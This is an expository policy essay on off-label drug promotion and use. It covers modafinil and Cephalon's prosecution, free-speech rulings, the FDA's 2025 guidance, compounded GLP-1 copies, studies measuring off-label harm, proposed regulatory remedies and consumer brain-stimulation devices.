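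Provigil soon became the most-used drug among people with narcolepsy, so Cephalon needed other users to increase sales substantially. In *Government's Memorandum for Entry of Plea and Sentencing*, the Justice Department quotes the company's plan to "expand use into other areas". Cephalon sent its representatives to psychiatrists, who seldom treat narcolepsy, and promoted the drug for tiredness, decreased activity and lack of energy. In January 2002 the FDA told the company to stop. Cephalon withdrew the written material, but its representatives kept promoting the drug for the same symptoms in person.

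Insurers wouldn't pay for Provigil as a treatment for fatigue, so according to the Justice Department's charges, Cephalon had its staff suggest that doctors use the billing code for idiopathic hypersomnia, a rare disorder of excessive sleepiness. Between 2001 and 2004 the company also gave more than $80 million for doctors' continuing education, which it used to promote unapproved uses of Provigil and two other drugs.

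### Shift work as a disorder

In December 2002 Cephalon asked the FDA to approve Provigil for excessive sleepiness, whatever the patient's underlying condition. Approval would have brought much of the drug's off-label use onto the label. The agency's advisers met the following September. BioWorld reported that they voted 6 to 2 that the drug worked for shift work sleep disorder, but split 4 to 4 on a broad indication covering "disorders of sleep and wakefulness". One adviser, the psychiatrist Lois Krahn, asked whether the FDA could stop people from using the drug to skip sleep altogether. Russell Katz, the FDA official in charge of the review, answered that complete control was impossible and that labelling and education were generally the agency's best tools.

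In January 2004 the FDA refused the broad indication and approved two narrower ones. One was for sleepiness in certain patients with obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops at night. The other was for sleepiness in shift work sleep disorder, a diagnosis for shift workers who cannot adjust their sleep to their working hours. Scholte and Yaqub note that the American psychiatric manual added this disorder only in 1994, after Cephalon had bought the drug. They estimate that the two new indications added between 13 and 35 million potential users in the United States. Sales grew by 51 per cent in the next year, though not only because of the new label.

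Critics who would rather change work schedules than medicate workers see this as medicalisation, with the FDA approving an enhancement under a medical name. The diagnosis also makes the use more respectable. *Modafinil in the media* (Coveney, Nerlich and Martin, 2009) analysed 77 British news items and found that journalists accepted using the drug to repair an abnormal body but used medical authority to criticise its use in a normal one.

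The defence is that only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of shift workers have the disorder, and that those who do can be badly affected. Hospitals and power stations also need staff at night, however humane the rota. In the main trial, published in NEJM, 209 people with the disorder took either modafinil or a placebo before their night shifts for three months. Of those taking modafinil, 74 per cent improved at least minimally, compared with 36 per cent of those taking the placebo. The drug made night work somewhat easier, but people taking it remained very sleepy. On a test of how long people take to fall asleep during the night, they stayed awake only 1.7 minutes longer than before treatment, compared with 0.3 minutes longer for the placebo group.

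In 2010 the European Medicines Agency recommended restricting modafinil to narcolepsy. It concluded that the evidence of benefit in shift work disorder and sleep apnoea did not outweigh the risks, which included serious skin reactions. The American label still includes all three uses.

### How far modafinil spread

Peñaloza, Sarkar and colleagues (2013) found in *Trends in on-label and off-label modafinil use in a nationally representative sample* that American use of modafinil grew almost tenfold between 2002 and 2009. Off-label use grew fifteenfold and approved use threefold. Almost 90 per cent of the patients had no diagnosis for which the FDA had approved the drug.

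Most of this use may not have been enhancement. Patients with depression received 18 per cent of the prescriptions and patients with multiple sclerosis 12 per cent, and both illnesses can cause severe fatigue. Neither the prescriptions nor the sales figures show how many healthy people took the drug to work longer, particularly if some of their doctors had learned to record a disease they didn't have.

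*The Prevalence and Cost of Unapproved Uses of Top-Selling Orphan Drugs* (Kesselheim, Myers and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern among older people on low incomes in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Between 1999 and 2005, patients without narcolepsy accounted for 87.8 per cent of modafinil use, though some of them had one of the two conditions added to its label in 2004. Of the other rare-disease drugs the researchers studied, imatinib, a cancer drug, went mostly to patients with the cancers on its label, while a skin patch for the pain that can follow shingles was, like modafinil, widely used for other conditions. The researchers suggest that modafinil and the patch spread because sleepiness and pain are common symptoms, so a doctor who sees a drug relieve one of them in a rare disease may readily try it for the same symptom in other conditions.

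Off-label use of the pain patch fell substantially in Pennsylvania after the state's programme began asking doctors to confirm that the use was approved. That kind of check works only where an insurer pays, so it does not affect a healthy person who buys modafinil with cash.

### Could the penalties deter?

In September 2008 Cephalon agreed to plead guilty to misbranding and to pay $425 million. The case also covered Gabitril, an epilepsy drug, and Actiq, a lozenge of the opioid fentanyl that the FDA had approved only for certain cancer patients. Promoting Actiq for migraines and injuries was far more dangerous than promoting Provigil for tiredness, so the penalty doesn't show how much Cephalon would have paid for promoting Provigil alone.

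Two years later Allergan agreed to pay $600 million over its promotion of Botox for headache, pain, muscle stiffness and cerebral palsy in children (Associated Press, 2010). The case did not concern Botox's use for wrinkles, which the FDA had approved in 2002.

| | Cephalon, 2008 | Allergan, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal part | $50 million | $375 million |
| Civil part | $375 million | $225 million |
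| Total | $425 million | $600 million |
| One year's sales, for comparison | $1,242 million (Provigil and Actiq, 2006) | about $1,000 million (Botox, 2006) |
| Total as months of those sales | about 4 | about 7 |

Allergan's penalty was the heavier of the two. About half of Botox revenue came from cosmetic use, so the $600 million exceeded the drug's medical sales in 2006, though sales had grown by 2010.

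Sales are a poor measure of what a company gains by breaking the rule, since many of them would have happened anyway. A better test for Cephalon starts with the growth. Provigil's annual sales rose from $146.2 million in 2001 to $691.7 million in 2006, and Actiq's from $50.1 million to $550.4 million:

- extra sales in 2006 compared with 2001: $545.5 million + $500.3 million = $1,045.8 million
- profit on them, assuming that the company kept 80 cents of each dollar: about $837 million
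- settlement as a share of that profit: 425 ÷ 837 = 51 per cent

Approvals and price rises also increased sales, so the share of the extra sales caused by illegal promotion is unknown. If it was half, promotion earned about $418 million in 2006 alone, almost as much as the whole settlement, in addition to the gains from earlier years. If it was only a tenth, the settlement was about five times what promotion earned that year. Cephalon could still reasonably have expected to come out ahead.

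The law allows larger fines, including fines of twice the company's gain, which make an offence unprofitable on average if the chance of being caught is better than even. But prosecutors must first show how much the company gained, and both cases ended in negotiated agreements. Cephalon's plea covered only nine months of 2001, although the government alleged that the conduct went on for years.

Most of what Cephalon paid settled claims that it had caused public insurers to pay for uses they did not cover. The case came to light because former employees sued over those claims under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The Justice Department's *Biopharmaceutical Company, Cephalon, to Pay $425 Million & Enter Plea* (2008) puts the award for one group at $46.5 million. If a company promoted an enhancer only to healthy people who paid for it themselves, there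 would be no false insurance claim and no such reward, so the company would probably face a smaller penalty and a lower risk of being caught.

The settlement didn't visibly reduce modafinil use. The Los Angeles Times' *Use of alertness drug modafinil takes off, spurred by untested uses* (2013) reported that one of the steepest increases came between 2008 and 2009. Doctors who were used to prescribing it presumably carried on, and users were recommending it to each other. The newspaper mentions a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who praised modafinil on a blog as a way to stay alert after long stretches of work, which he could legally do because he didn't make the drug.

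### The free-speech challenge

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for some patients with narcolepsy. In October 2005 a doctor secretly working for the government recorded Caronia agreeing that Xyrem could be used for chronic pain, fibromyalgia and daytime fatigue. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug.

On appeal the government argued that the recorded words were only evidence of Xyrem's intended use. Two of the three judges disagreed. They found that prosecutors had repeatedly told the jury that the promotion itself was the crime, and held that the First Amendment does not allow a prosecution "for speech promoting the lawful, off-label use" of an approved drug (quoted in Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, 2012, *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds*). The majority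 thought it odd to let doctors prescribe off-label while keeping from them what the manufacturer knew. Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented, arguing that the requirement to prove each use loses its force if a company may promote any use once it has proved one.

The ruling protects only truthful speech, and it doesn't reach drugs whose off-label use is itself illegal, such as growth hormone. Prosecutors may still be able to use promotion as evidence of intent if they frame the case more carefully. Bexis (2012), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, warned readers that off-label promotion had not become legal, because the court had overturned one man's conviction and had not ordered the FDA to do anything.

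Amarin, a small drug company, sued to get such an order. It sold Vascepa, a purified fish oil that the FDA had approved for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood. Amarin wanted to tell doctors about a trial in people whose levels were merely high. The FDA had approved the trial's design, and the drug lowered triglycerides, but the agency doubted that this would prevent heart attacks. In August 2015 the judge in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015) declared that the company could make truthful and non-misleading statements about this use, and that its proposed wording, after some changes by the court, met that standard. In March 2016 the government agreed to be bound by the decision, and Jones Day (2016) describes a procedure in the settlement that let Amarin ask the FDA to clear future statements.

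Amarin had already begun a much larger trial. It later found fewer heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vascepa, and in 2019 the FDA approved the drug to reduce the risk of both. Some researchers think the mineral oil used as a placebo exaggerated the benefit. Even so, doctors would have waited years for information that the company already had and that the FDA largely accepted as true.

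A similar argument for enhancement would be harder to win. Modafinil's average effect in rested people is small, so a truthful advertisement would be weak. A company that promised a better career would be claiming something no trial has shown.

### The 2025 guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published final guidance on the unsolicited information companies may send doctors about unapproved uses. It covers journal reprints, clinical practice guidelines, reference texts and digital resources for clinicians, according to Ropes & Gray (2025). If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*. The agency therefore does not plan to take the fourth step of the five-step argument based on that communication alone.

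The conditions are meant to separate information from advertising. The material must be truthful and not misleading, the research behind it must be scientifically sound, and the company should give doctors the information they need to judge the weaknesses of that research. The company should also state that the FDA has not approved the use, include the approved labelling, and keep the material separate from its ordinary promotion. The material may go only to professionals who make decisions about individual patients. The guidance does not let a company advertise an unapproved use to the public.

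A company doesn't have to submit the material to the FDA when it first shares it. The guidance sets enforcement policy and doesn't change the law, and the FDA marked it "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office had approved its paperwork requirements. Under it, the maker of modafinil could send a psychiatrist a sound trial in depressed patients. It could also send a trial in healthy volunteers if the study were good enough, but it could not include a brochure about using the drug to get more done.

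### The weight-loss drugs

The promotion rule assumes that the manufacturer makes the claims, but other sellers make many of the claims about GLP-1 drugs. These drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. The FDA approved the first in 2005 for type 2 diabetes. It approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017 as Ozempic, and a higher dose for weight loss in 2021 as Wegovy. It then approved tirzepatide, which also imitates a second hormone, for diabetes in 2022 as Mounjaro and for weight loss in 2023 as Zepbound.

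Unlike Cephalon, the makers of the weight-loss drugs proved the wider use in large trials. In a trial of 1,961 adults without diabetes, those on semaglutide lost 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, against 2.4 per cent on placebo. In another trial, of 17,604 overweight or obese people with heart disease, 6.5 per cent of the semaglutide group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, against 8.0 per cent of the placebo group. Nausea and vomiting are common, gallbladder disease and pancreatitis are rarer, and most people regain much of the weight if they stop taking the drug.

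The 2021 approval covered adults with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30, or at least 27 with a related condition such as high blood pressure. For someone 165 cm tall, those thresholds are about 82 kg and 73.5 kg. Uses of semaglutide differ in legal status and in evidence:

| Who takes it | Product | Status | Evidence of benefit |
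|---|---|---|---|
| A person with type 2 diabetes | Ozempic | Approved | Strong |
| A person with a BMI of 32 | Wegovy | Approved | Strong |
| The same person, without diabetes | Ozempic | Off-label | Strong, since the substance is the same |
| A healthy person with a BMI of 24 who wants to be slimmer | Wegovy | Off-label and cosmetic | Little, because the main trials excluded such people |
| Any of them | A pharmacy's copy | Unapproved drug with no indication | Borrowed from trials of the original |

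A thin person would probably lose weight too, since the drug suppresses appetite in anyone. But they would have no diabetes or heart disease for it to improve, and they would still face the side effects. They could end up worse off if they lost muscle or if the drug worsened an eating disorder.

### Copies and the companies that advertise them

American pharmacies may compound a drug for a patient whose needs the approved product does not meet, but they may not regularly make what is essentially a copy of a drug on the market. That restriction loosens when the FDA lists a drug as in shortage, as it did with semaglutide and tirzepatide in 2022. Pharmacies began making copies, and telehealth companies sold them for far less than Wegovy's list price, which was over $1,300 a month.

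The law on promotion restricts these sellers less than it restricts manufacturers. Lawfully compounded drugs are exempt from the requirement of adequate directions for use, which prosecutors used against Cephalon. The FDA's detailed rules on advertising prescription drugs apply to a manufacturer, packer or distributor, and a telehealth company can say that it is none of these because it only connects customers with clinicians and pharmacies. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds, a federal ban on advertising compounded drugs. During the 2025 Super Bowl, the telehealth company Hims & Hers advertised its weight-loss treatments without the risk information a manufacturer would have had to include.

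The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and gave the last producers until May to stop. Many continued by changing the product slightly, such as with an unusual dose or added vitamin B12, and calling it personalised. Pitts (2026), in *The Vitamin Alibi*, calls this "regulatory evasion". Some patients do need a different formulation, but it's unlikely that so many began to need added B12 just as the shortage ended.

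Enforcement has mostly consisted of warning letters, which carry no fine but tell the company to correct the violation or face a possible lawsuit or seizure. In September 2025 the FDA sent dozens to companies selling or advertising compounded GLP-1 drugs, many over claims that implied the copies were equivalent to approved products. In February 2026 Hims & Hers launched a copy of the new Wegovy pill and withdrew it within days, after the agency threatened action. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, telehealth firms for illegally marketing GLP-1* reports that the FDA has since cited more than two dozen other telehealth companies. That autumn the agency also warned a major compounding pharmacy about making copies in "inordinate amounts", according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*.

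These letters concern false claims and illegal copying. They don't cover a company that truthfully offers an appointment about weight loss and then prescribes a genuine drug to someone who isn't overweight. A clinician decides whether that person gets the drug, often after seeing only an online form with a weight the customer typed in.

Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *'Selling and marketing snake oil'*, reports that supporters of compounding argue it widens access, lowers prices and helps patients who need a version made for them. The first two arguments were strong when obese patients couldn't find or afford the approved drugs, and many buyers of copies had good medical reasons to want semaglutide. Both have weakened as supply has recovered and manufacturers have cut their prices for people who pay cash. Copies also carry risks. The FDA (2026) treats them as unapproved drugs, which means it hasn't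 reviewed their safety, effectiveness or quality, and some patients who measured doses from a vial have injected several times the intended dose.

### Trials or information

Modafinil's history partly supports the argument that limits on advertising push companies to run trials. Cephalon first tried to sell Provigil for tiredness without a broader approval, and applied for one eleven months after the FDA's warning. Its shift-work trial was probably already under way when the warning came, so the warning wasn't the only reason Cephalon sought approval. But Cephalon needed approval to advertise the use, so it ran a trial that gave American and European regulators evidence to assess, though they disagreed about it.

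Restrictions on promotion hurt patients whose doctors hear about a good treatment late. When Allergan pleaded guilty, Botox was approved in some 70 countries for children with cerebral palsy, according to Medical News Today, and the company had already applied for American approval for chronic migraine. The FDA granted it six weeks after the settlement, so at least one of the uses that Allergan had promoted illegally did work. But off-label promotion can also endanger patients. Cephalon promoted Gabitril for anxiety and insomnia, and the FDA later linked the drug to seizures in patients who did not have epilepsy.

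The 2025 guidance is a reasonable compromise for doctors treating sick people, since it lets them see the studies while the company still needs approval to advertise. It is less useful for enhancement, where the customer often decides to take the drug before looking for a prescriber. It also gives nobody a reason to study semaglutide in people of normal weight. A compounding pharmacy can't win approval for its copy, so it would gain little from paying for such a trial. The manufacturer could run one, but it would be asking the FDA to approve the drug for weight loss in people who are already thin, and it can already sell to them without that approval.

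## Measuring use after approval and acting on it

When a clinician prescribes semaglutide to someone of normal weight, nobody has to tell the FDA. American prescriptions generally don't have to state a reason, so a regulator can know how much of a drug a company has sold without knowing what people take it for. In *FDA Involvement in Off-Label Use* (Epstein and Abbott, 2015), a debate between two law professors, Ryan Abbott says that nobody systematically collects information on off-label uses and how the patients fare. In the European Union, according to *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use*, companies must report off-label use after a product goes on sale, but they can report only what they notice.

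Use can change quickly in the meantime. Off-label use of tiagabine, the epilepsy drug Cephalon sold as Gabitril, rose from 20 per cent of all use in 1998 to 94 per cent in 2004.

### Substitutes for a stated reason

Some researchers survey doctors at a sample of practices, who report their patients' diagnoses alongside the drugs they prescribe. The reason for each prescription therefore comes from the doctor who wrote it. But nobody follows the patients afterwards, and a sample of ordinary practices will include few anti-ageing clinics.

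Insurance claims cover far more people. By 2015, Abbott says, the FDA could use its Sentinel programme to search private insurers' data on more than 130 million patients. But a claim for a drug usually doesn't say what the drug is for, so researchers have to infer the purpose from the patient's other claims. If someone with both depression and insomnia fills a prescription for trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, the claims may not show which condition it is for. Claims also miss people who pay cash, as most buyers of enhancement do.

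Household surveys can record cash purchases, because interviewers ask families about the prescriptions they have filled. But the surveys depend on memory and honesty, and can miss drugs given by a clinician, such as botulinum toxin. Regulators also collect reports of side effects from doctors, patients and companies. These reports can reveal a new danger, but they don't show how many people took the drug without side effects.

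The most direct method is to make prescribers record the reason for each prescription when they write it. Researchers in Quebec have tried this on a large scale.

### How much use is off-label

The estimate that a fifth of American drug use is off-label comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which used a 2001 national survey of doctors to study 160 drugs. These were the 100 most-used drugs and 60 others chosen at random from those in common use (Dartmouth Medical School, 2006). Doctors mentioned the drugs for an off-label purpose an estimated 150 million times that year, or 21 per cent of all mentions. Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors often prescribe for pain, had the highest off-label share, at 83 per cent.

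About 73 per cent of the off-label mentions had little or no scientific support, so roughly 15 per cent of all use (0.21 × 0.73) was both off-label and poorly supported. For psychiatric drugs, AHRQ, a federal health research agency, puts the poorly supported share of off-label use at 96 per cent. In many cases, support is poor because nobody has run a good trial, not because the drug failed one.

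*Novel use of electronic health record (EHR)* (Eguale, 2012), a doctoral thesis at McGill University, describes the Quebec system. The system's software required family doctors to choose a reason for every drug from a menu or type one in. Of 410 eligible doctors, 113 took part, and they treated 50,823 patients between 2005 and 2009. After removing repeat prescriptions, Eguale classified the remaining 253,347. In 11.0 per cent of these prescriptions, Canada's regulator had not approved the drug for the stated reason, and 79 per cent of those unapproved uses lacked strong evidence. Eguale counted evidence as strong only if it included at least one randomised trial and favoured the drug's effectiveness, and a standard reference guide recommended the drug for most patients with the condition.

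Eguale also checked whether the recorded reasons were accurate. For 338 patient visits, interviewers telephoned the doctor within a day and asked what the drug was for, and the doctor had to answer without looking at the software. The recorded reason was right 97 per cent of the time. Some mistakes came from gaps in the menu, as when a doctor chose "pain" because fibromyalgia wasn't listed.

The Quebec figure is lower than the American one partly because Eguale studied all the drugs these doctors prescribed to adults, while Radley and colleagues studied 160 drugs and included children. Eguale also left out unapproved doses and age groups, and counting them would have raised the total.

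The newest broad American estimate of off-label prescribing is in Blankart and Lichtenberg's *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (2025). They analysed about 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 people reported in a national household survey between 2016 and 2021. They found that 25 per cent were off-label if a prescription counts as approved whenever the patient has any condition on the drug's label. The share was 44 per cent if only the condition linked to that prescription counts. Someone with depression who takes trazodone only to sleep is an approved user under the first definition but an off-label user under the second.

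The second definition is closer to what an authority wants to know, but it depends more on people accurately reporting why they take each drug. The choice of definition can matter a great deal for a single product. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimate that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019 and that at least 85 per cent were off-label.

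### How much harm

In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) measured harm among 46,021 of the Quebec patients, who had started 151,305 new prescriptions. They tracked each drug until the patient stopped taking it or the study ended in 2010, and counted 3,484 side effects that doctors had recorded, usually as the reason for stopping. Nausea, headache and muscle pain were among the most common.

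| Type of use | Events per 10,000 person-months | Excess over approved use | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | – | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 7.2 | 1.44 |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 9.2 | 1.54 |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.4 | 0.9 | 1.10 |

A person-month here is one patient taking one drug for one month. The rate of 13.4 comes from Eguale's thesis, where the other rates differ from the published ones by at most 0.1. The hazard ratio compares the risk with that of approved use, after adjusting for measured differences between patients and drugs.

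If 1,000 people each took a drug for a year for a poorly supported off-label use, they would have about 11 more recorded side effects than 1,000 people taking drugs for approved uses (12,000 person-months × 9.2 ÷ 10,000). Measured differences in the patients and the drugs they took account for roughly a quarter of that excess. Applying the hazard ratio of 1.54, which adjusts for those differences, to the approved-use rate gives an excess of about 6.8 per 10,000 person-months (12.5 × 0.54), down from 9.2.

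Differences that the researchers couldn't measure may explain more of the association. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, the pharmacist Tobias Dreischulte suggests that patients who receive off-label drugs are probably already more vulnerable, which may be why companies left them out of trials. The researchers also adjusted only for broad drug classes. The central nervous system class, for example, combines anticonvulsants, two-thirds of which were prescribed off-label, with antidepressants, a third of which were. If anticonvulsants cause more side effects whatever the reason for taking them, some of that difference would look like an effect of off-label use.

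Doctors may also watch an untested use more closely and stop the drug sooner when a patient complains. Eguale found more recorded side effects among patients who saw the same doctor more consistently, probably because the doctor had more chances to notice them. But a patient with a severe reaction might go straight to hospital and never appear in these records, so the true rates of harm could be higher for every type of use.

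Patients whose off-label use was well supported had a low rate of harm, which is some evidence that patients' vulnerability doesn't explain all of the extra harm. But that group had only 82 events in the thesis, and its hazard ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.88 to 1.38. The study doesn't prove that uses without strong evidence caused the extra harm, but it gives an authority good reason to look at them first.

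Blankart and Lichtenberg also found that people with more off-label prescriptions were in worse health, but they call this a correlation because sicker people may receive more such prescriptions. Approved use wasn't always safe either. In 56 per cent of prescriptions that matched the label on their broader definition, the patient had another condition for which the label or a similar source advised against the drug, compared with 49 per cent of off-label prescriptions.

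### Enhancement is mostly missing

Almost all of this off-label use is treatment. The 28 off-label prescriptions in Eguale's accuracy check were for complaints such as nerve pain, insomnia, anxiety and alcoholism. A doctor who gave modafinil to a healthy lawyer would have had to pick a medical reason from the menu or type in the real reason. The Quebec doctors were also family doctors, whom few people see for cosmetic injections.

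Off-label use and enhancement are different categories, so even a complete count of off-label prescriptions would omit botulinum toxin for frown lines, which is an approved use, and students who take a friend's stimulants.

The Quebec rates of harm are hard to apply to healthy users. Patients taking one or two drugs had 4.4 events per 10,000 person-months, compared with 19.1 for those taking eight or more. A healthy person who takes one enhancer probably has a risk closer to the lower rate, but has no illness for the drug to relieve.

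An authority needs other methods to estimate enhancement use. It can survey healthy people anonymously about what they take and why. It can also compare sales with the number of known patients, as the Associated Press did for growth hormone, though the excess sales will include drugs used for off-label treatment as well as for enhancement.

### Responding in steps

Abbott and Ian Ayres, a Yale law professor, proposed in their 2014 article "Evidence and Extrapolation" that the FDA let off-label use begin but tighten the rules if good evidence doesn't follow. UCLA Health's *UCLA, Yale professors propose new regulations for off-label uses* lists the proposal's main elements as better reporting, more testing after approval, and several grades of warning. Abbott and Ayres meant these measures to supplement review before sale. FDA (2017) argued that it is inadequate to rely only on remedies after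 a product is on the market, because people may already have been harmed.

The mildest response is to record why a drug was prescribed. Abbott and Ayres would put diagnostic codes in companies' reports to the FDA, in reports of side effects, in claims to Medicare and Medicaid (the main public insurance programmes) and, for some drugs, on the prescription itself. Researchers could use the data once details identifying patients were removed.

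Quebec's experience suggests that doctors can accurately record why they prescribe a drug, but doctors there had good reasons to be honest. The software used their answers to fill in the patient's list of health problems and to warn of dangerous combinations, so a false answer would produce false warnings. The system also didn't penalise doctors for prescribing off-label. If patients could lose insurance cover because of an honest answer, some doctors would probably enter an approved disease instead, as Cephalon's representatives encouraged them to do for Provigil. A separate category for people without a disease would help measure use for enhancement, provided that clinics taking cash had to use it and doctors faced no penalty for choosing it.

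**Requiring a trial.** Since 2007 the FDA has been able to make a company study a drug's serious risks after approval. It could go further and require the company to test whether the drug is safe and works for an unapproved purpose once, say, 100,000 people a year take it for that purpose. Companies would then have less to gain from encouraging untested use.

Such trials can be large. Suppose one group has side effects at the Quebec rate for approved use, about 1.5 per cent of people over a year, and another has them at the rate for poorly supported use, about 2.6 per cent. A trial would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The total, about 5,200, is almost ten times as many people as Allergan's two frown-line trials enrolled.

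Richard Epstein, Abbott's opponent in the debate, objects that the FDA already keeps useful drugs from patients for too long. He says bringing a new drug to market costs well over a billion dollars and takes seven or eight years of clinical trials. Abbott replies that the cost estimate comes from an industry-funded study and that companies don't disclose their real costs. Testing another use of a drug already on sale should cost much less than developing a new drug, so Epstein's figures overstate the burden of this rule.

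Deciding who would pay for the trials is the harder problem. In Quebec, 17.0 per cent of prescriptions for drugs approved before 1981 were off-label, compared with 8.0 per cent for drugs approved after 1995. Old drugs have usually lost their patents, and several companies sell cheap copies. Off-label prescriptions for trazodone brought in $247 million in the United States in 2019, but only about $12 each, and no single manufacturer would recover the cost of a large trial. A threshold rule would work for such drugs only if public money or a levy on all the sellers funded the trials.

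Insurers already tie payment to evidence to some extent. AHRQ (2024) describes public and private payers that refuse to cover off-label use, limit coverage or make patients pay more. Abbott and Ayres propose letting the FDA put a "grey box" on a drug's label to stop Medicare's drug plan and Medicaid from paying for a use if the drug's maker has failed to produce evidence for it in time.

It is unclear how well this works. Doctors in Quebec had to justify prescribing drugs on a restricted list, and only 2.9 per cent of prescriptions for those drugs were off-label. But the figure for heart drugs was 3.3 per cent, so the kind of drug may explain the low rate better than the restriction does. In a Swiss study that Blankart and Lichtenberg cite, insurers were no more likely to pay for an off-label cancer drug when trials supported its use.

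Cancer patients could lose most from a strict payment rule. Epstein thinks 75 to 90 per cent of cancer drug use may be off-label, and Abbott accepts that the share can reach 90 per cent for some rare cancers. Epstein would rely on voluntary bodies such as the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which collects current evidence and advises doctors which drug to try first, something an FDA label doesn't do. Abbott welcomes their advice but worries that industry funds some of these bodies. An insurer could use such guidance to distinguish between unapproved uses. Rosoff and Coleman, for example, separate uses with high-quality evidence from those with some evidence, those justified by a need to innovate, and those with no justification.

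**Changing the label.** The FDA can add a warning about a particular unapproved use to a drug's label, as it did in 2005 after such use of tiagabine was linked to seizures. Unlike a payment rule, a warning can protect people who pay cash, but only if their doctors act on it. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite research on drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, which found that new warnings and policies did not reduce hospitals' prescribing for unsupported uses.

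Abbott and Ayres would add two stronger measures. For some drugs that already carry the FDA's most serious warning, patients would have to give informed consent to off-label use, which would at least tell them that the use is unapproved. The second, a "red box," would prohibit specified uses. It would work much like the growth hormone law, except that the FDA, rather than Congress, would choose each prohibited use. But Congress would first have to give the FDA that power, and inspectors would still have to find out why a doctor had prescribed the drug.

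**Withdrawing the product** stops lawful supply for every use, good or bad. In the 1990s American doctors prescribed two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine, together, a combination the FDA had never approved. Healio (2015) lists heart valve damage among the known harms of this off-label use. Fenfluramine's maker withdrew it in 1997 at the FDA's request, while phentermine stayed on sale. In 2020 the FDA approved fenfluramine again, at lower doses, for seizures in a rare, severe childhood epilepsy, under a REMS that requires regular heart scans.

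## Products that avoid approval by making no medical claim: consumer brain devices

A regulator can warn about a drug, restrict it or withdraw it because a company applied for approval to sell it, but many makers of brain devices never apply. They sell headsets for focus, sleep or calm without mentioning disease, and reach healthy people without a doctor or a prescription. According to the *neurotech market atlas* by CFG, a European think tank, consumer firms now make up 60 per cent of neurotechnology companies and have outnumbered medical ones since 2018.

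### Stimulating the brain and recording from it

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a weak current through the scalp between two damp electrodes, usually 1 to 2 milliamps for 20 to 30 minutes. The current slightly shifts the resting voltage of nerve cells, so that they respond more or less readily to other signals, but it is too weak to make them fire by itself. The equipment is simple enough for hobbyists to build from a nine-volt battery.

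The electrodes in an electroencephalography (EEG) headset record the brain's tiny voltages, and software turns them into a score for something like focus or fatigue. A wrong score could mislead the wearer, but the headset can't burn the skin or push current into the brain.

Stimulation has a good safety record in laboratories. Bikson and colleagues (2016), in *Safety of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, found no serious or irreversible injury in more than 33,000 sessions. Those sessions followed research protocols, whereas a home user can stimulate every day for months or put the electrodes in the wrong place. In an open letter to home users that year, a group of neuroscientists warned that the current reaches more of the brain than the area under the electrodes, that its effects may last, and that a gain in one ability may come with a loss in another. In a small experiment by Iuculano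 and Cohen Kadosh (2013), stimulating one brain region helped people learn an invented number system but made them worse at using it automatically, and stimulating a different region had the opposite effects.

### The FDA's wellness test

The FDA reissued its policy on general wellness products on 6 January 2026. The agency does not intend to check whether a product covered by the policy is a device, or whether it meets the rules for devices. The maker can therefore sell it without registering it, seeking authorisation or reporting injuries. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets two conditions a product must meet to be covered.

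One condition of the FDA's wellness policy is that a maker may promise to improve or maintain a function associated with general health as long as it mentions no disease. Acceptable subjects include relaxation, sleep, self-esteem and "mental acuity", and the FDA's examples include claims to improve concentration, problem-solving, multitasking and decision-making. A claim to "enhance learning capacity" also qualifies. A maker may mention certain chronic diseases, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle may reduce their risk or help people live well with them. Under the policy, a maker can claim that a product helps people manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder.

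The other condition is low risk. A product fails this condition if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also advises companies to consider whether the agency already actively regulates products of the same type.

Brain stimulators don't meet the low-risk condition. The FDA lists a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low risk, because of the risks of electrical stimulation. A company therefore needs authorisation to sell a stimulator for memory in the United States, although the same claim would be acceptable for a computer game.

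Some companies have sold brain stimulation devices without FDA authorisation. Halo Neuroscience, for example, sold a headset to athletes from 2016. The FDA has rarely taken public action against such products, but California's health department announced the recall of a home tDCS kit in 2013.

Software and hardware also have different legal positions. In 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress removed software from the definition of a device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out how the law and the FDA's policy fit together for low-risk products:

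| Purpose | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| General health, with no link to disease | Not a device, by law | The FDA chooses not to enforce device rules |
| A healthy lifestyle that may reduce the risk or impact of a chronic disease | The FDA chooses not to enforce device rules | The FDA chooses not to enforce device rules |

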